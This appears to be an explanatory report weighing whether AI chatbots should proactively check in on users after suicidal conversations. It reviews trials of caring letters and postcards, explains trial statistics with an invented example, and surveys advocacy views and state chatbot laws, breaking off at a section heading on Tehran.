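# Should AI systems check in on users at risk of suicide? The evidence from caring letters, texts and follow-up calls

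## What a check-in is and how its effect is measured

A proactive check-in is a message or call that a service or an AI system starts, without a request at that moment, to ask how a person is or show concern for them. For about half a century, health services have tried check-ins with people after a suicidal crisis, beginning with letters that the American psychiatrist Jerome Motto sent to former patients. Researchers use the term "brief contact interventions" for the wider group of letters, postcards, crisis cards, texts and calls that include little or no therapy. In the simplest kind, called caring contacts, the sender expresses concern in short messages over months or years and asks nothing of the recipient.

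AI chatbots could also send check-ins. Suppose a user told a chatbot last night that they wanted to die, then closed the app and has not returned. The company that runs the chatbot has the conversation on its servers and can send the user a notification. Should the chatbot message the user before they return?

### Answering a user and writing first

AI companies now respond to suicide risk mostly within conversations that users have opened. *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes measures that range from crisis-line referrals to calming techniques borrowed from therapy. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out to make its model respond properly when someone voices suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. To do this, OpenAI uses "safety summaries", which carry the earlier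 warning signs into later chats for a limited time. None of these measures reach a user who stays away. An optional feature called Trusted Contact, which NPR describes in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, can alert a friend or relative, but this is different from writing to the user.

To message a user first, an AI system needs a memory of earlier chats, a way to start without a prompt, and a channel to the person. ChatGPT now has all three. Since 25 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), even free users can set up three scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day. Paying users can have a "dot", a personal agent that works in the background. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and promised, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, that they "find ways to help before you ask". *Your Google Messages chats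 are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (Sood, 2026) reports that a dot can also start a conversation by text message and remember what the user told it elsewhere. For now, only Pro subscribers in the United States have that version.

The advertised uses include flagging price drops and scheduling conflicts. A message about last night's conversation would use the same system for a purpose the user never set. A user could also schedule ChatGPT to ask how they are every evening. That still counts as a check-in, since nobody requests the message at the moment it arrives.

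OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder, in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, calculated that this was 1.2 million people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. NPR later applied the same share to 900 million users and got 1.35 million.

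Both totals depend on one uncertain estimate. OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially, and that a system tuned to catch most of these rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Even if two in three flags were false alarms, about 400,000 people a week would remain. OpenAI gave no figure for how many users stop writing after these conversations, the group a check-in would address.

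Some users at risk of suicide may confide only in a chatbot. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. She had described her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for months, while her parents, closest friend and therapist did not know how bad things were.

### Why health services follow up

The risk of suicide is exceptionally high in the weeks after a stay in a psychiatric hospital, so health services do not usually wait for a patient to get back in touch. In *Meta-analysis of suicide rates in the first week and the first month*, Chung, Hadzi-Pavlovic and colleagues pooled the available studies and found 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week after discharge and 2,060 in the first month. A person-year is one person followed for one year, so the first figure shows how many patients per 100,000 would die if the first week's risk lasted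 all year. For the week itself, that is about 57 deaths per 100,000 patients, or roughly one in 1,800. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because Chung and colleagues found signs that studies with high rates were more likely to be published.

Among Finnish patients who had been in hospital for depression, the suicide rate fell quickly after discharge. *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression* gives a rate of 6,062 per 100,000 person-years in the first days, 2,474 between the end of the first week and the end of the first month, and 478 in the second year.

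A chatbot user is probably less like these patients than like people who go home after visiting an emergency department for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Wang, Swaraj and colleagues found a pooled suicide rate of 483 for that group in *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings*. Even this comparison is loose, because those people had reached a hospital.

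Many patients get no further care in this period. *Follow-Up Timing After Discharge and Suicide Risk* (Che, Gwon and Kim, 2023) found that 35.5% of 76,462 people in South Korea had no outpatient visit within 30 days after a psychiatric admission. In the United States in 2022, 70.1% of discharges led to a follow-up visit within 30 days under one common type of commercial plan, compared with 57.1% under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, according to NCQA's *Follow-Up After Hospitalization for Mental Illness*. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* (Thomas, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 42% of adolescents who had attempted suicide missed their first appointment after hospital and a quarter attended none. In Ireland, almost half of the self-harm patients whom emergency departments sent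 home had no referral to mental health services, according to *Discharged from the emergency department following hospital-presented self-harm*.

A light message that reaches everybody looks attractive under these conditions, especially because clinicians are poor at telling who is in danger and when. In *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 140 Swedes who died by suicide within three months of leaving psychiatric care. Neither earlier attempts nor the doctor's last risk assessment distinguished those who died early from those who died later, and the researchers lean towards following up every patient. Because everyone in the study had died, it provides evidence about the timing of suicide but cannot show whom a service should have picked out.

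England now requires follow-up contact within 72 hours of discharge. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's official inquiry into suicide by mental health patients, shows that suicides in the first week after discharge used to peak on days 3 and 4, but peaked on days 4 and 6 in 2020–2023. Appleby and colleagues worry that the early contact has postponed deaths rather than prevented them. The peaks were 20 and 19 deaths, so the shift could be due to chance, but it is a good reason to call for trials.

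The messages are plain. *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention* (Arias, Sperber and colleagues, 2023) describes letters that an Ohio health insurer planned to post each month to people who had recently left jail. One begins "Sometimes we need someone to have our back"; another includes the line "Know that we care about you and are here to support you." Each letter expresses concern and lists phone numbers, but doesn't require the reader to do anything, such as keep an appointment or return a form. The letters don't mention jail or treatment. The writers dropped "best wishes" because focus groups that included people who had been in jail said it sounded insincere to readers who were struggling.

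Letters like these invite the recipient to call but do not depend on it. Some text programmes are one-way, meaning that the recipient cannot hold a conversation with the sender. In the hospital programme that Thomas and colleagues built, a teenager who texts back gets an automatic reply with crisis contacts. In a two-way programme, a person reads the recipient's messages and replies. A chatbot fits neither description well, since it can answer at length without a person involved.

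### Four outcomes that trials count

Whether check-ins work depends on which outcome researchers count. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan, and is usually measured by questionnaire. Self-harm is deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the intent. A suicide attempt is self-harm with intent to die, and suicide is death from such an act.

These outcomes differ greatly in frequency. *Suicidal ideation among mental health patients at hospital discharge* reports that 48.9% of patients in Alberta had suicidal thoughts on leaving a psychiatric unit. Repeated self-harm is less common. *Evaluation of a national clinical programme for the management of self-harm* reports that, in Irish emergency departments, another visit followed within three months in 7.2% of cases without a recent history of self-harm and 33.5% of cases with one. On the pooled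 rate above, about one patient in 600 dies by suicide in the month after a psychiatric admission.

A message might reduce suicidal thoughts without preventing deaths, or the reverse, so a benefit on one outcome is weak evidence of a benefit on another. Thomas and colleagues mention a meta-analysis in which caring contacts reduced self-reported suicide attempts within a year but did not significantly reduce suicide deaths.

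The measured effect also depends on where the counts come from. Hospital records miss people who harm themselves and never seek treatment. They can also make caring letters look less effective than they are, because a letter that leads someone to go to hospital after an overdose adds an episode to the letter group's count. Questionnaires avoid these problems but miss everyone who does not fill them in, quite possibly the people who are doing worst. Deaths are the most reliable measure, but suicide counts still depend on how deaths are classified. Appleby and colleagues include deaths registered as "undetermined" in their suicide figures, and recorded rates in England and Wales rose after 2018, when coroners began to apply a lower standard of proof.

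### Reading a trial result

In the Korean data, patients who saw a clinician within a week of discharge later died by suicide at a rate about 18% lower than patients with no visit in the first month. The visit itself may not explain the difference, because people who keep appointments differ from people who don't. Within 30 days, 72.7% of women had a visit, compared with 57.1% of men and 41.4% of patients with a substance use disorder. Che and colleagues adjusted for sex, age and several other factors, but they had no data on social support, and a patient whose family can drive them to the clinic may be safer because of that support alone. The study also counted deaths only from day 30, after the period of highest risk.

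Randomization deals with the first problem. A computer assigns each person to a group by chance, so the groups are alike on average in everything except the contact, including traits nobody recorded. Arias and colleagues planned to split about 43,000 people leaving Ohio jails evenly between six monthly letters and usual care. Usual care is whatever treatment people would receive anyway. It varies widely between countries and decades, and a letter adds less where the usual service already phones everyone.

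Before the trial starts, the researchers name a primary outcome, by which they will judge the intervention. In the Ohio trial, it is suicide attempts that led to medical treatment. Other outcomes, such as emergency visits or new arrests, are secondary. This distinction reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result for an effect. If a letter had no effect and the researchers tested twenty separate outcomes, an average of one would appear "significant" by chance.

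In an invented example, 2,000 people go home from an emergency department after self-harm. Half receive monthly messages for a year and half receive usual care.

| Outcome within 12 months (invented data) | Messages (1,000 people) | Usual care (1,000 people) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated self-harm | 110 | 150 | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.91) |
| Suicide | 4 | 6 | 0.67 (0.19 to 2.36) |

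The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds of self-harm are 110/890, or 0.124, with messages and 150/850, or 0.176, with usual care. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 0.70. A ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with contact, and 1 means no difference.

Odds ratios make effects look slightly bigger than changes in risk do. Here the odds of repeat self-harm fell by 30%, while the risk fell by 27%, from 15% to 11%. That is 4 fewer people in every 100, so the service had to write to 25 people to prevent one from harming themselves again.

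Chance alone would produce some gap between two groups of this size. The confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The calculation starts with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio (−0.356) and its standard error, which is the square root of 1/110 + 1/890 + 1/150 + 1/850, or 0.134. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm, then converting back to odds ratios, gives an interval of 0.54 to 0.91. The whole interval is below 1, so the messages probably reduced self-harm, though the reduction could be large or small.

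The second row has almost the same odds ratio, but it is based on only ten deaths, too few to show whether the messages affected suicide. Its interval runs from a four-fifths reduction in the odds to more than a doubling. It would be equally wrong to report that the messages "had no effect on suicide" or that they cut it by a third.

The result also depends on who is counted. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in the message group had changed their number and never received anything, and 40 of them harmed themselves again. An analyst might leave them out because messages cannot help people who do not get them. That leaves 70 cases among 800 people, and the odds ratio improves from 0.70 to 0.54 although nobody's outcome has changed. This improvement is spurious because people who lose their phones tend to have more troubled lives, and the usual-care group still includes such people. Sound trials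 therefore analyse all randomized participants in their assigned groups.

A trial would need nearly 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in suicides from 6 to 4 per 1,000 people. Very few trials in this field are close to that size, so most count self-harm or suicide attempts instead. Even Arias and colleagues, whose trial had 43,000 people, chose attempts as their primary outcome, expecting about 5% of participants to make one within six months.

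## Four views on whether an AI system should make contact first

Most people who write about chatbots and suicide discuss what a chatbot should do once a user brings up suicide, but few have said whether it should message that user the next day. Their arguments still lead to four views: that AI systems should check in, that they should get people to check in instead, that they may check in only if the user arranged it in advance while well, and that they should never make contact first. Several people hold more than one of these views.

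### AI systems should check in

The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* makes the clearest request for check-ins. The foundation, which works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, thinks disclaimers and redirects do too little for a young person in distress. It wants AI products to help with safety planning on the spot, offer one-tap links to parents and counsellors, and send "caring-contact nudges 24 to 72 hours later".

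Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, belongs to a coalition that wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies. In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), she explains that the coalition urged developers to use lessons from decades of suicide prevention, including caring contacts. She does not say there whether the chatbot itself should send them.

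The best reason for letting an AI system make contact first is its reach. Stacey Freedenthal, a social work academic who hid her own suicidal thoughts as a young woman, writes in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) that chatbots could help "far more people than conventional mental health services can". She does not propose that they write first, but her argument easily applies to that too. A hospital can only post letters to people it has seen, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) notes that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. For some users, the company that runs the chatbot may be the only organisation that knows anything is wrong. Sending another message costs the company almost nothing, and a user who doesn't want the message can ignore it.

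Some of these users also have nobody else. Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor on OpenAI's well-being council, has said that bonds with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all" (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*).

However, the Jed Foundation's proposal is weaker than its name suggests. Caring contacts continue for months or years and usually come from a service that has met the person. The proposal involves one or two automatic messages within three days, which is a different intervention, so the evidence for caring contacts doesn't automatically apply to it.

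### AI systems should get people to check in

Whiteside also thinks chatbots "should act less like 'therapists' and more like bridges". She told NPR that building relationships and telling "a real human" how she feels are "acts of recovery". Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist on the same OpenAI council as De Choudhury, has written that AI "must support the bedrock of human well-being, social connection". On this view, a kind message from a chatbot imitates the human connection that protects people, and it would be better for the system to get a friend to call.

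Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, told NPR that without ChatGPT her daughter's distress would probably have spilled over into her relationships with her parents, best friend or therapist. If so, a check-in from the chatbot might have reinforced Rottenberg's habit of confiding in it instead of them. Freedenthal disagrees, though one case can't settle the question. In *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), she calls it unfair to blame the chatbot for Rottenberg's secrecy, since people hid suicidal thoughts long before AI, and she thinks confiding in a safe chatbot is better than being entirely alone with them.

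*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for a bridge. It models the chatbot on a "community helper", a teacher, religious leader or peer who learns to notice warning signs, listen and connect someone to care. The chatbot would ask directly about risk, look for a next step the user could manage, and perhaps rehearse a call to a crisis line. Kaveladze and colleagues object to chatbots that recite a hotline number and refuse to continue, which they blame on companies' fear of liability. Half of the fourteen authors worked for Microsoft during at least part of the writing, so they have a stake in the more permissive rules they recommend, though the clinical argument doesn't depend on their employment.

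OpenAI has adopted part of this approach with Trusted Contact, which asks a friend or relative to check in on the user. But the people who most need company may be the hardest to connect with others. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, says in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others, and she doubts that a bot can help them get past this belief. Partnership on AI says that some users prefer talking to AI and do not want to be handed off to a person.

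The bridge idea also leaves unclear whether a chatbot may write first. If it writes the next morning to ask whether the user has someone to call, it is checking in, even though it aims to connect the user with a person. Whiteside and Kaveladze's group mostly describe conversations the user started, so it's unclear whether they would accept this message.

### AI systems may check in only by prior arrangement

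One could argue that AI check-ins are acceptable only when the user set them up while well. Nobody quoted here has argued this, and those who came closest were talking about contact with a friend or relative. People in focus groups run by Whiteside's team wanted to choose such a person in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer all users the choice "when they are not yet in an emergency".

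Whiteside says suicidal thinking works like tunnel vision, and people in that state struggle to solve problems or remember how they coped before. So someone who is well can better judge whether a morning message would help, how it should be worded and whether it could safely appear on a locked phone. A message that the user designed is also unlikely to feel like spying. Freedenthal lists fear of the police and forced hospital stays among the reasons people conceal suicidal thoughts, and this arrangement leaves them in control. Users can already set up a simple version with ChatGPT's scheduled tasks.

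Optional check-ins would reach fewer people because they help only those who hear of them. NPR found that ChatGPT did not mention Trusted Contact to a new user at sign-up. Lockman expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to name a contact. If they are also reluctant to arrange check-ins, the scheme will mostly serve people who already know they are at risk and have told someone.

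### AI systems should not make contact first

Lawmakers have come closest to this view, though only to protect children. Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw minors into an emotional relationship with a companion chatbot. The first technique listed is "Reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". The rule is in the enacted law, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, and takes effect in 2027.

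New York has since gone further, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), which draws on the bill text, describes two relevant bans. A chatbot may not produce unprompted questions or content about a user's emotions. It also may not use information about the user's well-being that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The bans cover minors and anyone whose age the company has not checked. Penalties are up to $25,000 per violation, and the bill text gives a start date of 1 January 2027.

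Read literally, New York's law would forbid the Jed Foundation's nudge for two reasons. A message sent 24 hours after a suicidal conversation is unprompted, and it relies on information that is too old. The same wording could even stop a chatbot from using what a suicidal 16-year-old told it the day before, although OpenAI has been researching ways to make its model respond appropriately when such a user starts a new chat. The law's definition is broad, but whether it covers general-purpose chatbots is unsettled. Bot Mutiny's list of banned features also has no exception for following up after a crisis.

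All twelve state laws reviewed by Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Oregon also requires further intervention if a user keeps expressing such thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Legislators are worried about chatbots that pursue a child's attention, not about intervention itself. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, The Nexus of Privacy asked Washington to extend its ban on manipulative techniques to everyone, because "Many adults are vulnerable too!"

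One could also argue against any first contact, for adults as well as children, starting from how poorly an AI system can guess who is at risk. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, knows of no scalable, highly accurate way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. She describes a test in which a chatbot treated a remark about wondering about death lately as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Wrongly flagging someone as suicidal could lead to "privacy-invasive" interventions, and merely inferring someone's mental state creates sensitive health data.

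Even when someone is correctly judged to be at high risk, it is hard to predict what will happen to them. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

Users may also feel watched. One of Freedenthal's readers valued ChatGPT partly because it "leaves no trace and generates no paperwork". A notification about last night's conversation would leave a trace, and a partner or parent might see it on the user's phone. Freedenthal predicts that "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it" if ChatGPT starts notifying the police, hotline staff or other people. A message to the user alone is much milder, but it would still show that the company had kept the disclosure and acted on it.

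Another concern is the company's motive. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model behind general-use chatbots is "to keep you engaged as long as possible". The psychiatrist Allen Frances, writing in Psychiatric Times, accuses OpenAI of making engagement "nearly its sole priority". Unlike a hospital, which gains nothing when a former patient rereads its letter, a company that sends a notification is always inviting the user to open its app.

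A false alarm matters a great deal if it triggers a call to the police, but little if it only triggers a friendly, general message. The objection about engagement is harder to answer, because better detection would help with mistaken guesses but would not change the commercial motive.

### Which views fit together

The Jed Foundation combines three of these positions in one letter. Besides calling for nudges, it tells companies to switch off personalized notifications for young users, and not to replace human connection or personalize anything based on a young person's "crisis signals". Yet a nudge that follows a suicidal conversation is a personalized notification based on a crisis signal. The foundation presumably intends to exempt safety messages, since it directs the notification rule at features "intended to drive engagement", but a regulator would have to write that exemption into the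 rules.

Other views are easier to combine. An adult could agree, while well, to receive short messages that contain no questions or requests and mention a friend the adult has chosen. This would satisfy supporters of prior arrangement, partly satisfy those who want check-ins, and point the user towards a person. A state could allow this for adults and still ban unprompted emotional messages to children.

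An AI system cannot check in on users by default and also contact only those who arranged it beforehand. The main reason for having AI systems check in is to reach people whom no service is following up with, and many of them will not have arranged anything.

### The questions that divide them

The case for checking in by default depends largely on whether light, repeated messages prevent self-harm or suicide attempts. If they do, not sending them would leave some preventable harm to happen, and the case becomes much stronger. If they have no effect, the case fails, because a default programme would still intrude on large numbers of people. Checking in by prior arrangement would then be easier to justify, since some users may want the messages simply for comfort.

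A second uncertainty is whether the message must come from a person. A letter may help because the reader knows that somebody took the trouble to write it. If so, an automated message would lack what makes the letter helpful, and AI systems should concentrate on prompting people to make contact. But if a timely reminder that help exists is enough, software can send it.

Whether check-ins should require consent depends on how people react to messages they never agreed to. Default check-ins are defensible if most people welcome them and the rest can easily opt out. But if unexpected contact makes people stop confiding, companies should require prior arrangement or send no check-ins. It also matters how many people would sign up in advance, because a strict consent rule would leave everyone else without check-ins.

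The risk of dependence varies with what users do after reading a message. If a user calls a sister, every side would welcome that. If users instead spend longer with the chatbot and see less of other people, that is a reason to ban first contact, or at least to send only messages that direct users solely to humans. Companies can easily count replies to a check-in but not calls to a sister, so their usual measures could make a harmful programme look successful.

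Finally, somebody may answer a check-in by saying that they are about to attempt suicide. Wilcox wants a trained human to be able to join the conversation, and Freedenthal wants companies to employ permanent teams of professionals who can take over. If systems can recognize danger and such people are available, both checking in and building bridges become safer. If not, the argument for staying silent is stronger, because the company would be inviting disclosures it cannot handle. One-way messages avoid part of this problem, and so does prior arrangement, in which the system follows a schedule set by the user instead of guessing when to write.

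## Trials of letters, postcards and emails

The belief that letters can prevent suicide rests mainly on one trial, which Jerome Motto began in San Francisco in 1969. According to the National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, Motto got the idea partly from letters that had helped him feel remembered while he served in the Second World War.

### Motto's letters

*A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) describes Motto's attempt to help people who leave psychiatric hospital and refuse further treatment. His team identified 3,005 people who had entered nine inpatient units because of depression or a suicidal crisis, and a researcher interviewed each of them for two to four hours. When the team checked thirty days after discharge, 1,939 had accepted treatment and kept it up, 843 had declined treatment or dropped it, and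 223 had died, could not be found or did not answer. The team randomly assigned 389 of the 843 to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

The letters came from the researcher who had interviewed the patient in hospital. They arrived monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for four more years, for a total of 24 letters in five years. In a typical letter, the writer noted that some time had passed since the patient's stay, added "we hope things are going well for you", and invited the patient to send a note if they wished. The writers avoided asking for information or action. They worded each letter differently, typed it individually and responded to anything the patient had written back.

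About a quarter of the recipients replied warmly. One told the writer, "You are the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered," and took the persistence as proof of sincerity. Eleven people asked the team to stop writing, and it did.

| Year after discharge | Suicides, letters (389 people) | Suicides, no contact (454 people) | Running total, letters | Running total, no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
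| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 (2.3%) | 19 (4.2%) |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 11 (2.8%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 6 to 15 | 10 | 5 | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

After two years, the suicide rate in the letter group was about half the rate in the other group, and Motto and Bostrom report that this difference was statistically significant. The difference over the full five years of letters was not significant, and by year 14 the two groups had the same rate. Motto and Bostrom think the effect wore off as the letters became rarer and then stopped.

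### How far to trust the San Francisco result

The two-year result is based on 23 deaths. There were 7 suicides in the letter group, and there would have been about 14 if its suicide rate had matched that of the others. The odds ratio is 0.50, and the simple calculation used for the invented trial above gives a confidence interval of 0.20 to 1.23, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

Motto and Bostrom's result was statistically significant partly because they used a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. Their p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the letters had no effect, was 0.043. An ordinary two-tailed test would double it to 0.086, above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

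The result also depends on the choice of two years. Motto and Bostrom had reasons to look at that period, because suicide is most common soon after discharge and the letters were most frequent in the first year. But the programme lasted five years, and they do not say that they chose the shorter period before seeing the deaths. In years 3 to 15, there were 18 suicides in the letter group and 10 in the other, about twice the odds. This evidence of harm is about as strong as the evidence of benefit in the first two years, and chance could easily explain both. Alternatively, the letters may have postponed some deaths, which is what Appleby and colleagues fear about early follow-up in England. Even then, the letters would have given some people more years of life.

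The randomization raises a further doubt. Motto and Bostrom do not explain how they assigned patients, and a fair coin would split 843 people as unevenly as 389 and 454 only about one time in 40. They counted everyone they contacted at least once in the letter group, but it is unclear what they did with people they meant to write to but never reached. If they left those people out, that would explain why the letter group was smaller. It would also make the letters look better than they were, because people who are hard to find tend to be at higher risk. Among the 223 patients whom the team could not classify before randomization, 15.7% died by suicide within five years, though some of them had died in the first month.

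The trial also compared the letter group with a control group that was receiving no treatment when the trial began and heard nothing more from the project. People in the letter group had a named person to write to, and some patients or relatives who were embarrassed about having refused care asked the letter writer to help them get back into it. So the letters may have worked partly by helping people return to treatment.

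Later writers often leave out these limits. Jobes and Chalker (2019), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, call the trial "a transformative discovery" and write that the letters reduced suicides, without mentioning that the difference was significant only for two years. The result was a good reason to run more trials, but on its own it does not show that letters prevent suicide.

More intensive contact does not necessarily work better. Motto and Bostrom mention an earlier programme, run by Robert Litman, in which volunteers kept up a relationship with 200 high-risk patients for two years. The patients' depression and personal relationships improved, but their suicide rate was no lower than in a control group.

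### Postcards in Newcastle

With Motto's encouragement, Carter, Clover and colleagues in Newcastle, Australia, turned the letters into postcards. Their trial, *Postcards from the EDge project*, enrolled 772 people aged 16 or over whom a regional hospital service had treated for self-poisoning between 1998 and 2001. They assigned 394 to usual care and 378 to usual care plus eight postcards in sealed envelopes, sent over 12 months. The trial had a Zelen design, so the researchers randomized patients first and then sought consent only from the postcard group. Seventy-six people in that group refused the cards, and 20 in the control group got them by mistake, but the researchers analysed everyone as assigned.

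These cards were less personal than Motto's letters. According to *ALGOS*, the plan for a later trial, all eight had the same text, which began "It has been a short time since you were here at the hospital". Even the card that came a year after discharge therefore began this way. The programme cost less than 15 Australian dollars per person.

Carter and colleagues measured two main outcomes, with different results. Within a year, 15.1% of people in the postcard group had returned to hospital after poisoning themselves again, compared with 17.3% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the postcard group had 101 repeat episodes, compared with 192 in the control group. The rate ratio, which compares the number of episodes per person, was 0.55 (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.87).

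The published figures show where the missing episodes were.

| Repeat episodes within 12 months | Control: people | Control: episodes | Postcards: people | Postcards: episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 0 | 321 | 0 |
| One | 38 | 38 | 34 | 34 |
| Two | 10 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Three or more | 20 | 134 | 8 | 37 |
| Total | 394 | 192 | 378 | 101 |

Twenty people, about 5% of the control group, accounted for 70% of its episodes. Without the people who repeated three or more times, the control group had 58 episodes and the postcard group had 64. So the cards made no visible difference for people who repeated once or twice. The whole benefit came from the postcard group having fewer frequent repeaters, with fewer episodes each.

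The postcards may have caused this by helping people who would otherwise have come back repeatedly. But chance may also have put more of those people in the control group. If the cards did nothing and six of the 20 frequent repeaters, with the average of 6.7 episodes each, had been assigned to the postcard group instead, the totals would have been about 152 episodes in the control group and 141 in the postcard group, and the difference would have almost disappeared.

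A split as uneven as 20 to 8 would arise by chance less than one time in 20, so luck is not the most likely explanation. Carter and colleagues also used a statistical model that allows for some people repeating far more often than others, but the result still depends on 28 people out of 772.

Counting episodes and counting people are both legitimate. Episodes matter to a hospital because each one fills a bed, and the postcard group used 110 fewer bed days in the first year. Each episode also endangers the person. But only the count of people shows how many the cards kept from harming themselves again, and that count barely changed. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judged its check-ins by the number of alarming conversations, since a few users who have them every night could decide the result.

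The gap in episodes lasted, with a rate ratio of 0.49 at two years. In *Postcards from the EDge*, Carter, Clover and colleagues counted 252 episodes in the postcard group and 484 in the control group after five years, a rate ratio of 0.54. The share of people with any repeat was again similar, at 24.9% with postcards and 27.2% without. Slightly more people in the postcard group were admitted to a psychiatric hospital at least once, but that group had 447 admissions in total, compared with 710 in the control group. In each group 22 people died, including five by suicide in the postcard group and six in the control group.

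The effect lasted surprisingly well. In the four years after the last card, the postcard group still had only about 54% as many episodes per person as the control group, almost exactly the ratio during the year of cards. In Motto's trial, by contrast, the effect faded while the letters were still arriving. Carter and colleagues suggest that their patients had learned other ways of coping, which is possible, but the ratio would also stay constant if the groups had differed from the beginning.

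Carter and colleagues checked that the groups were alike at the start, and 17% of each had an earlier admission for self-poisoning. But the groups could still have differed in how often those people had been admitted. One of their later analyses avoids this problem by including only the 643 people with no earlier admission. Among them, the rate ratio after five years was 0.76, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.18. That would be a useful reduction if it were real, but it is much smaller than the headline reduction and may be due to chance.

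### Christchurch and the problem of earlier self-harm

An imbalance of this kind did occur in New Zealand. Beautrais, Gibb and colleagues (2010), in *Postcard intervention for repeat self-harm*, recruited people who had come to psychiatric emergency services in Christchurch after self-harm. The intervention group received six cards in a year, with wording close to Carter's. The envelopes carried only a code and a post office box as the return address, so nobody else at home could tell who had sent them.

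The researchers planned to enrol 700 people but stopped at 327 because clinical staff were reluctant to recruit and an early look at the data strongly favoured the cards. There had been 14.4 further visits to the psychiatric emergency service per 100 people sent cards, compared with 33.3 per 100 people not sent them. Stopping a trial early because of a strong result can overstate the benefit, since early results vary widely and researchers are most likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the effect.

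At the end of the year, the total number of hospital visits for self-harm still seemed to favour the cards, at 57 per 100 people compared with 78 in the control group (rate ratio 0.73). As in Newcastle, the share of people who returned at least once was similar, at 25.5% in the card group and 28.2% in the control group.

Beautrais and colleagues then looked at the year before the trial. The postcard group had averaged 0.31 visits for self-harm per person, and the control group 0.61. The postcard group therefore started with about half as many visits, a gap as large as the whole effect in Newcastle. As in Newcastle, the share of people with any earlier visit had looked fairly well balanced, at 15.8% and 19.4%. After they adjusted for earlier visits, the benefit disappeared, with the rate ratio rising from 0.73 to 1.07 (interval 0.80 to 1.43).

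The group sent cards still had somewhat fewer visits when only the psychiatric emergency service was counted, but the difference was no longer statistically significant under the stricter threshold the researchers had set to account for an interim analysis.

Carter and colleagues call the Christchurch result equivocal, correctly noting that the researchers had not planned the adjustment and that the trial ended with fewer than half the people it needed. The trial cannot exclude a modest benefit, especially because its statistical model assumed that episodes were independent, which makes the interval too narrow when a few people account for many of them. But earlier self-harm is one of the best predictors of later self-harm, so the adjusted figure is more believable than the unadjusted one. The Newcastle team published only an unadjusted figure as its main result.

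### Tehran

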